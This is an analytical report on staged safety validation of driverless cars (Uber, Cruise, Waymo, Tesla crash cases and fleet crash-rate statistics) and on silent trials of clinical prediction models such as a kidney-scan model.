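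Uber had also changed the software. It now kept an object's recorded movements when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the pause. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This is weak evidence that it would avoid other crashes, because the engineers already knew this one in detail.

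### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company controlled by General Motors, was already running a commercial service when one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco junction and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at about 7 mph.

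In its recall report, Cruise said that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and responded by trying to leave the traffic lane. Leaving the lane can be right after a minor scrape, since a stopped car may cause another crash, but it is dangerous if someone could be under the car. Bringing a car to a safe stop after a crash therefore includes deciding whether it may move again.

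Supervised road tests were unlikely to expose this fault, because a test driver who felt the impact would probably have kept the car still. A simulation or track test could have exposed it if engineers had put a dummy under the car and continued the test after the first contact. They didn't need to foresee the other driver's part in the crash, since a person can end up under a car in many ways.

Cruise also failed to tell regulators plainly what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said company staff had shown it video of the first stop but not of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show the full video but that connection problems may have prevented officials from seeing it clearly. It also found that staff had not mentioned the dragging.

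The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October but let it keep its permit to test with a driver. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. In 2024 it resumed testing in other cities with people at the wheel. Federal authorities fined it for incomplete and false crash reports, and that December General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

The three-week gap between the crash and the suspension shows how much staged validation depends on honest reporting. The regulator that London and Danks proposed could send a company back a stage only after learning what had gone wrong, and until then the company could keep running driverless cars with the same fault.

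### Waymo and school buses

Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars in the 2025–26 school year, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one Austin case, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. Education Week (2026) reports that police in both cities issued citations, and that some videos also show human drivers passing the buses.

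The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a fault in cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with its signals on. In certain circumstances, they set off again before the signals were switched off. The cars therefore needed to stay stopped as well as brake. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in the autopilots they tested, which failed most often when switching from waiting to going.

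A track test with a real school bus could have exposed the fault if the test had lasted as long as a real stop. A car that waits 15 seconds and then drives off while children are still boarding would pass a test that ends after 10 seconds. Engineers could also write the legal requirement as an explicit rule that a car stopped for a bus must not move until the lights are off and the stop arm is back in. They could check that rule in thousands of simulated stops, although the car would still need to detect the signals correctly.

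Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said the new version did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district reported five more violations that month, after Waymo had said the update was in place. It asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was solved. Such a pause would have narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) by place and time without ending service elsewhere. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had paused these operations or planned to. On 10 December Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software.

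A violation on 12 January 2026 involved a different kind of mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was loading students on an undivided road in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus.

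The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A fourth human driver passed the bus, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus and another driver followed, but nobody hit a student.

The car had stopped correctly but set off after a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could have designed it to treat such an answer more cautiously. Suppose the software is 95% sure that the signals are on, and agents answer wrongly 1 time in 100. If an agent answers "No", there is still a 16% chance that the signals are on. Waiting unnecessarily would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while leaving too soon could kill a child, so the car should stay stopped. A second, independent "No" would cut the chance to 0.2%, but two agents looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake.

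Waymo could test this part of the system before any car reaches a street. It could show agents recordings of buses with their signals on and off, in glare and rain, and count the wrong answers. It could also feed wrong answers to a car on a track and see whether the car drives past the bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistance.

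The violations continued. The NTSB is also investigating one on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said every affected car had the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

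Neither statement gives a failure rate. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 25 buses in 10,000 encounters before the update and 30 in 40,000 encounters after it. Most of the violations would have come after the update, yet the rate would have fallen by 70%. Waymo's citation count has a similar weakness, because police don't cite every violation and there are far fewer school buses on the road in summer. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of encounters before and after it, and a separate count of violations that followed a wrong answer from an agent.

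NHTSA has not yet reported a result, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put its release in 2027 or early 2028.

### Waymo in Santa Monica

Investigators have not identified a software fault in the fourth case. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran into the road from behind a large SUV.

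The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. Waymo said that the car hit her at under 6 mph and that, according to a computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The model supports a claim about reactions. It estimates how much a human driver in the same place and at the same speed would slow down once the girl appeared. With hard braking of 8 m/s², starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner accounts for the difference between 14 and 6 mph. A computer could plausibly have that advantage, and it is valuable because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph. But a small change in the assumed human response time would alter the comparison considerably.

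The comparison also leaves out how fast the driver would have been going before the girl appeared. A parent who had just dropped off a child might have driven past the queue at 10 mph, and another driver might have been doing 25. A model that starts both drivers at 17 mph can't show which of those speeds would have been more typical, or whether 17 mph was sensible.

Basic mechanics suggests that a slightly lower speed would have prevented this crash. If a car brakes at a steady rate b over a distance s, its speed falls from v to u according to:

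u² = v² − 2bs

By Waymo's figures, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph or less before it hit the girl, so the braking term 2bs was at least 17² − 6² = 253 (in mph²). A car approaching at 15 mph would need only 15² = 225 to stop, and it would have more distance for braking because it would cover less ground before it began to brake. With the same brakes and response time, and the girl appearing at the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her. At 25 mph, the same car would have hit her at about 19 mph or more.

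The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph school zone. If the car had kept to 15 mph until it passed the queue, it would probably have stopped in time, and the slower speed would have added less than 2 seconds for every 100 metres. There were good reasons for the software to drive cautiously: it was about 8:30 on a Friday morning, the car had just stopped in front of the school, and the queue could hide children.

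Approach speed is therefore a more useful question for Waymo and its regulators than reaction time, because a slower approach could have prevented a crash that even a very quick reaction did not. Asking about speed also exposes a gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't run out. But one crash isn't enough to determine the right speed, since a car at 15 mph would also have hit the girl if she had appeared a few metres closer. Waymo could simulate children emerging at many distances, measure how injuries and delays change with speed, and then check the braking on a track with a dummy.

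NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has published a final finding.

### Assumptions, human backup and the moments after a crash

Several of these failures began with an assumption about context. Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, and Cruise's allowed a car to move after a crash without confirming that nobody was underneath. A typical description of an ODD would not reveal either assumption. Uber's ODD excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but not streets where people crossed between junctions. London and Danks wanted developers to give regulators such assumptions along with the car. Testers could then create a scenario where each assumption is false, without waiting for an accident.

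Human backup failed in both Tempe and Austin, under very different conditions. The test driver in Tempe had to stay alert through long uneventful periods and then act within seconds. The remote agent in Austin had to answer a specific question sent by a stationary car, and a delay would have done little harm. Remote assistance is better suited to decisions where the car can wait safely, but agents still make mistakes. If a fleet's agents answered 10,000 questions a day and got 1 in 1,000 wrong, they would give 10 wrong answers daily.

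An attentive test driver can also hide faults like those in the Cruise and school-bus cases, because she would probably keep the car stopped. Once the company removes her, the software has to make those decisions alone for the first time. Developers therefore need to test these decisions before the driverless stage, either in simulation and on a track or by having the test driver not intervene in controlled situations.

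After the Santa Monica crash, the Waymo car stayed in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later, after the girl had walked off the road, directed the car to the kerb. This was much safer than the Cruise taxi's automatic attempt to pull over. But it was also an easier case, because the girl was not under the car, so it doesn't show what a Waymo car would do with someone underneath it.

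Case reports can show how a failure happened, but not how often. Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so the reports omit the trips on which similar software handled a jaywalker or a school bus correctly. Some failures are also easier to discover than others. The Austin bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, but most junctions have no equivalent. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week it had no documented violations, which could mean Waymo's cars behaved better there or that nobody recorded their mistakes.

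Now that investigators know a woman pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, the right track test is easy to describe, but beforehand it would have been one of thousands of possible tests. Uber had less excuse than most for not running it, because it already trained its drivers for jaywalkers. The evidence also varies in depth. The NTSB spent 20 months on the Tempe crash, while its accounts of the two Waymo incidents are preliminary and could change.

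## Crash records of driverless fleets in service

Counts of a fleet's crashes and miles driven show how often it crashes, which case reports don't. Waymo publishes both counts for its driverless cars, which have crashed far less often than human drivers on city streets. The figures are less informative about testing in simple scenarios before complex ones, because they combine new districts with old ones and leave out freeways.

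### How researchers build a human benchmark

Researchers calculate the crash rate of human drivers by dividing the crashes in police records by official estimates of miles driven. Waymo uses records from the counties where it operates and counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then adjusts for where its taxis drive within each county.

Adjusting for where the cars drive can reverse a result. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5. If the fleet's rate is 4, it is 33% higher than the human average for the city but 20% lower than the rate for human drivers with the same mix of downtown and suburban miles.

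Police never hear about some crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it counts every 68 reported crashes as 100. This raises the latest benchmark for human drivers from about 2.6 to 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city.

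An airbag deployment is a clearer outcome, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone complains of pain. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag crashes because no estimate exists. If people fail to report some of them, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes when they compare a fleet with national records, because a fleet's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. The national rate to compare with a fleet's is therefore 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, not 1.9 crashes per million miles.

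### From 64 crashes to a rate ratio

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, is the main independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. It covers Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The federal crash reports it uses include scrapes that most drivers would never report, so Teoh and colleagues had to remove those first.

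Three researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering several companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing events on private property, events with a person driving and events that weren't crashes left 736. The researchers then read each report and kept the 159 incidents that at least two of them judged an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

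Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the counts needed to work out the result:

- Waymo: 64 crashes / 50 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 900,509 crashes / 222 billion miles = 4.06 per million miles
- Rate ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32, or 68% lower

Waymo's crash rate was about 60% to 76% lower (95% confidence interval, based on 64 crashes). This interval accounts for chance but not for the uncertainty added by the researchers' judgement. Even if they had wrongly discarded half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still have been 37% lower.

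The overall human crash rate pools all four areas, so it is weighted by where people drove rather than where Waymo did. The results for each city avoid this problem, and they vary widely. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher.

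Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own research, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the president of IIHS said the current reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies have to report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand won't remain practical as fleets grow.

### Waymo's published studies and later updates

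Waymo's own researchers have published comparisons of its crash record with that of human drivers in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023 and found that injury crashes were 80% less frequent than the human benchmark.

The latest of these peer-reviewed comparisons, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes were all significantly less frequent than in the human benchmarks. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was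 significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

Waymo updates its figures online between papers. It uses the method from the papers, but journal reviewers haven't checked each new set of results. The newest update covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
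|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals account only for chance variation in those counts, not for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

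In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures are not directly comparable because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, and Waymo's benchmark allows for unreported injuries and for its taxis' use of busier districts.

Waymo's safety record is least impressive for rear-end collisions. It counted 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of all its injury crashes, compared with 169 expected from the benchmark. At intersections, it counted 15 injury crashes compared with 404 expected. Most of the improvement in rear-end collisions comes from Waymo's cars avoiding the vehicle ahead. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

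In the independent preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found a similar pattern without using mileage. Among the more serious crashes, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes and turns across oncoming traffic made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The finding about turns is less certain because a language model classified the crashes using the companies' own reports.

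### Empty cars, slow streets and average drivers

Driverless taxis often have nobody inside who could be hurt, and Jang found that 52% of driverless cars that crashed were empty. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt 44% of the time if the driverless car had a passenger, 14% of the time if it was empty, and 28% of the time overall. If every Waymo car had carried a passenger and the same proportions applied, Waymo would have had about 56% more injury crashes, but its rate would still have been about 72% below the benchmark.

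Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference. An empty taxi benefits the public because nobody inside can be hurt, but that isn't evidence that it drives better.

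Another objection is that the "average" human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, which includes those people, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a ride with a careful friend needs a comparison with careful drivers.

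Insurance claims provide a partial check. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study covering 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims against Waymo than against drivers overall, and 90% fewer than against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the gap. Waymo did the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent.

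Slower streets may explain part of Waymo's lower crash rate. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for district but not for individual streets. If its taxis tend to take the slower of two parallel roads, some of the difference in crash rates comes from the route rather than the driving. Choosing slower roads makes passengers safer, but that benefit wouldn't carry over to a service that has to use fast ones.

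Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. If a Waymo taxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo's crash rate doesn't rise. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it could favour Waymo if its cars disrupt traffic more often.

### Deaths remain too rare

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about them. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and depends on a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads.

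The three crashes that caused serious injury or death are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.9 such crashes per 100 million miles. This rough upper limit is well above the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The count may rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

Showing that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers may take fewer miles than the billions in RAND's table, which assumed a car only 20% safer. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths, a fleet total of about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that their death rate is below the national rate. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the start of 2028. It would still need a benchmark for deaths on the streets where its cars drive.

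### When the fleet reaches new conditions

Staged validation requires evidence that a car which did well in one place will do well in the next. Waymo's pages don't compare crash rates before and after each expansion, but subtracting the totals it published for December 2025 from those for June 2026 gives a rough picture. The number of injury crashes is in brackets:

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
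|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 (40) | 0.51 (12) |
| San Francisco | 0.77 (41) | 0.48 (14) |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 (34) | 0.82 (24) |
| Austin | 0.65 (7) | 0.39 (4) |

The rate fell in every city while the fleet drove about 92 million more miles, which is encouraging. But some of the changes are based on only a few crashes, and not every measure fell. In Los Angeles, airbag crashes rose from 0.21 to 0.38 per million miles, based on 8 crashes in the earlier period and 11 in the later one. Chance could easily explain that rise.

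In Atlanta, the newest city in the comparison, Waymo had 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, or 0.81 per million, compared with a human benchmark of 6.44. Its cars were clearly safer than Atlanta's drivers by this measure. It is much less clear whether they did as well as in the cities added earlier, because 7 crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.33 to 1.67 per million miles.

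A small sample also explains IIHS's result for Austin. Waymo had driven about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers at the study's average rate would have had about two crashes over that distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been far below the human rate instead of 4% above it. Waymo's later figures for Austin, over 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

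Waymo therefore has to drive many miles in a new city before a moderate problem becomes visible. Suppose its normal rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and its true rate in the new city is twice that. Over 15 million miles, the normal rate would produce about 10 crashes. At the doubled rate, Waymo would have an 84% chance of recording at least 16, enough to rule out chance with 95% confidence. A fivefold rise would probably show within 2 million miles. The first few months of service can therefore reveal a very large rise in risk, but not a doubling.

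Waymo compares its crash record in a new city with that of human drivers only after its cars have driven enough miles there. In September 2025, its comparison left out Atlanta, where it had no reported crashes, and Mountain View, where it had two that caused only property damage (Waymo, 2025). It first included Atlanta in June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Waiting is good statistical practice, but it means that regulators can't use these comparisons in a new service's first months, when it is least proven.

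Waymo's headline percentages exclude freeway driving because, the company says, it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. They therefore leave out the freeway incidents that led California to restrict the service. The figures also don't measure how the cars perform in heavy snow, since the five cities get very little of it.

The evidence on darkness is mixed. Jacobs reports that Waymo had a higher share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did, but a taxi fleet may drive more at night. Waymo can't adjust for time of day because its data on human mileage are annual averages. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared crashes in similar conditions, as Jang describes. They found that automated cars were less likely to crash than human-driven cars in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn and dusk. Their data combined automated driving systems with driver assistance, so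 the result may not apply to driverless taxis.

Comparing a fleet's crash rate with its own earlier rate would give better evidence. Each company would publish its monthly miles and crashes from the first driverless day in each city, split by road type, light, weather and software version. Both sets of figures would come from the same company, so nobody would have to estimate how many crashes went unreported. Researchers could also use minor crashes, which are common enough to show a change in the crash rate sooner. They would still need to separate the effect of a new district from that of new software.

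Some of this is already possible. Waymo lets anyone download the miles its cars have driven by small map area and a list of its crashes, most of them with postcodes. A researcher could subtract one release's figures from the next and compare newly added districts with older ones.

### Waymo's areas and Tesla's wide release

Waymo extends its driverless service one area at a time. Tesla instead gave a large number of owners a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which works on many kinds of road while the owner watches. In June 2025 Tesla started a taxi service in Austin with safety monitors on board, and it has since removed the monitors from some cars.

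Waymo's approach makes its safety claims fairly easy to check, because its cars are compared with human drivers in the same districts. A fault found in one city can also delay expansion to the next. But preparing each area takes work, and conditions absent from the early cities, such as snow, remain untested for years.

The best argument for Tesla's approach is the variety of conditions its cars encounter. Its customers drive on country roads, in storms and through towns that no taxi company would choose first, so its engineers can find rare problems while a person can still take over. Kalra and Groves argued that cars improve faster when many of them are on the road, and supervised cars could provide some of that experience before anyone removes the driver. If the software learned to drive well everywhere, Tesla could enter new cities quickly.

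The drawback of this variety is that ordinary owners act as the backup. IIHS warns that supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Like a test driver's miles, theirs reflect the combined performance of the car and the person.

Tesla's taxi service has also moved through stages. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin, two of which caused minor injuries, when CBS News published *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The total reached 17 in a federal release covering incidents up to mid-May 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*. By then Tesla had a small fleet without monitors in Texas and had begun building the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*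 (Loynds, 2026) put the Cybercab's total at eight crashes about two months after its service launched, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage.

Comparisons of crash rates between driverless cars and human drivers can easily mislead. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs cites a calculation by the website Electrek that Tesla's taxis had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, or one per 55,000 miles. The article compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. But the human figure appears to count crashes rather than the vehicles in them, and Tesla's nine include minor incidents that most people wouldn't report.

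In IIHS's data, 22% of reported incidents were serious enough that an ordinary driver would have reported them to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had two such crashes, or 4 per million miles, about the same as the human rate in IIHS's study. With only two crashes, the true rate could be from 0.5 to 14 per million miles. The share may also be higher for Tesla, because a 2025 rule change removed some trivial incidents from the reports. All these cars had human monitors, who may have prevented other crashes.

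It isn't always clear who was driving, either. Until May 2026 Tesla asked the regulator to withhold parts of its crash reports. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the full versions show that at least two crashes happened while remote staff were driving. In one, the remote driver went over a kerb and hit a metal fence. These crashes are evidence about Tesla's service but not about its automated driving.

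Tesla says its supervised system has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. In the newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, which is critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) argues that the system's record is getting worse as owners use it more in cities. Motorhead counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Over roughly the same period, the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%.

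More city driving doesn't explain these numbers very well, and it can't be the whole cause. After adjusting for the shift in miles, crashes per mile must have grown faster on highways than in cities, or fallen less. Whether the rates rose at all depends on how much total mileage grew. The periods for crashes and miles also don't match exactly.

| | Waymo's driverless taxis | Tesla's taxis | Tesla's supervised system |
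|---|---|---|---|
| Person on board who can take over | None | A monitor in some cars | The owner |
| Roads in the figures | Surface streets in five areas | Mainly Austin | City streets and highways |
| Crashes counted | 183 with injuries | 17 of any severity | 950 with airbags |
| Period | All driverless miles to June 2026 | June 2025 to mid-May 2026 | January to September 2026 |

Austin offers the best chance of a fair comparison, because Tesla and Waymo both run taxis there. Tesla would need to publish its miles without a monitor and the number of injury crashes in those miles. By the zero-event formula, about 920,000 such miles without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that Tesla's rate is no higher than 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin. Showing that it is no higher than Waymo's own rate of 0.52 would take nearly 6 million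 such miles without an injury crash.

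## Whether the approach carries over to other autonomous systems

Waymo and Tesla can be compared fairly in Austin because their taxis drive a known number of miles on known streets, and somebody usually notices when one crashes. Other autonomous systems may lack these advantages. A hospital tool that predicts illness has most of them, or good substitutes, but a general-purpose AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out tasks) has few.

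### What makes staging workable for cars

An operator can enforce much of an operational design domain (ODD) in software. The car already measures its position and speed, so the software can keep it inside a map boundary and under a speed limit. Weather limits are harder to enforce because the car has to recognise the weather. A boundary also limits the harm from an undiscovered fault, since a taxi confined to 50 square miles can only hit people within that area.

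A driverless car that can't handle a situation can often stop, which usually causes no more than a delay, but stopping in the wrong place is dangerous. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, describes a Cruise taxi that braked halfway through a left turn in June 2022 because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The other car hit it, injuring passengers in both.

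Stopping also works less well for a whole fleet than for one car. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), Cummings recalls that during a power cut in San Francisco the previous December, Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. A developer that relies on stopping therefore has to test what happens when many cars stop at once.

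Driverless cars' crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers, and most crashes leave dents, injuries or witnesses. Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of its San Francisco crash, but it could hardly have hidden the crash itself. Testing in stages also requires early failures to be small enough to learn from. A crash can kill, but the operator can take the rest of the fleet off the road the same day.

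| Condition | Driverless taxi | Hospital prediction tool | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable limits | Map boundary and top speed | Patient's age, ward, type of scan | Tools and accounts, but not purposes |
| Safe fallback | Usually stopping | Normal care without the prediction | Stopping, unless a task is half done |
| Human benchmark | Crashes per mile | Normal care, ideally in a randomised trial | Only for particular jobs |
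| Visible failures | Most crashes | Few, unless someone follows up | Some |

### A kidney-scan model that failed its silent trial

Clinical AI can be tested in a silent trial, which has no full equivalent in driving. The model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. This tests the model under real conditions without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

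*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* puts the silent trial third of six stages. Developers first build the model on past records, then check it on records from other places and periods. The silent trial is followed by early use by clinicians, a randomised trial against conventional care, and monitoring after release. The model stays "locked", or unchanged, during the silent trial, whereas car companies often change their software during testing.

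Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* how this worked at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model analyzes ultrasound scans of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases clear up by themselves, but some infants need surgery for an obstruction. Doctors usually repeat the scans every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have painful tests that involve radiation. A reliable early prediction could spare many of these infants the tests.

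The researchers measured the model by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Kidneys | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past scans | A random fifth of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
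| Same 523 scans after a correction | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. It would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only missed obstructions, just as a car that never turned would pass a test that counted only collisions.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image files. The model had learned from processed JPEGs, but the new scans were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new scans as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. A regulator who knew only which patients the model was for would have had no reason to ask about file formats, so London and Danks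 wanted developers to disclose this kind of hidden assumption.

The second silent trial is better evidence than the corrected result, because the researchers had used the first set of scans to find the correction. In the second trial, the model flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys, but it also flagged about 293 of the 636 unobstructed ones, so only 1 in 5 flagged kidneys was obstructed. Only about 2 of the 345 kidneys it cleared were obstructed, so the model would be more useful for reassuring families than for choosing patients for surgery.

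Even those figures depend on surgeons' decisions, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to relieve an obstruction. If surgeons operated on some infants who would have recovered anyway, the model's predictions of obstruction in those infants would be counted as correct.

Large drops like this one are probably unusual, but smaller ones are common. *DEPLOYR* reports silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records, partly because some information in the historical database wasn't available when the models had to make their predictions. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, had a similar fault. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. The tool looked accurate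 in internal tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals.

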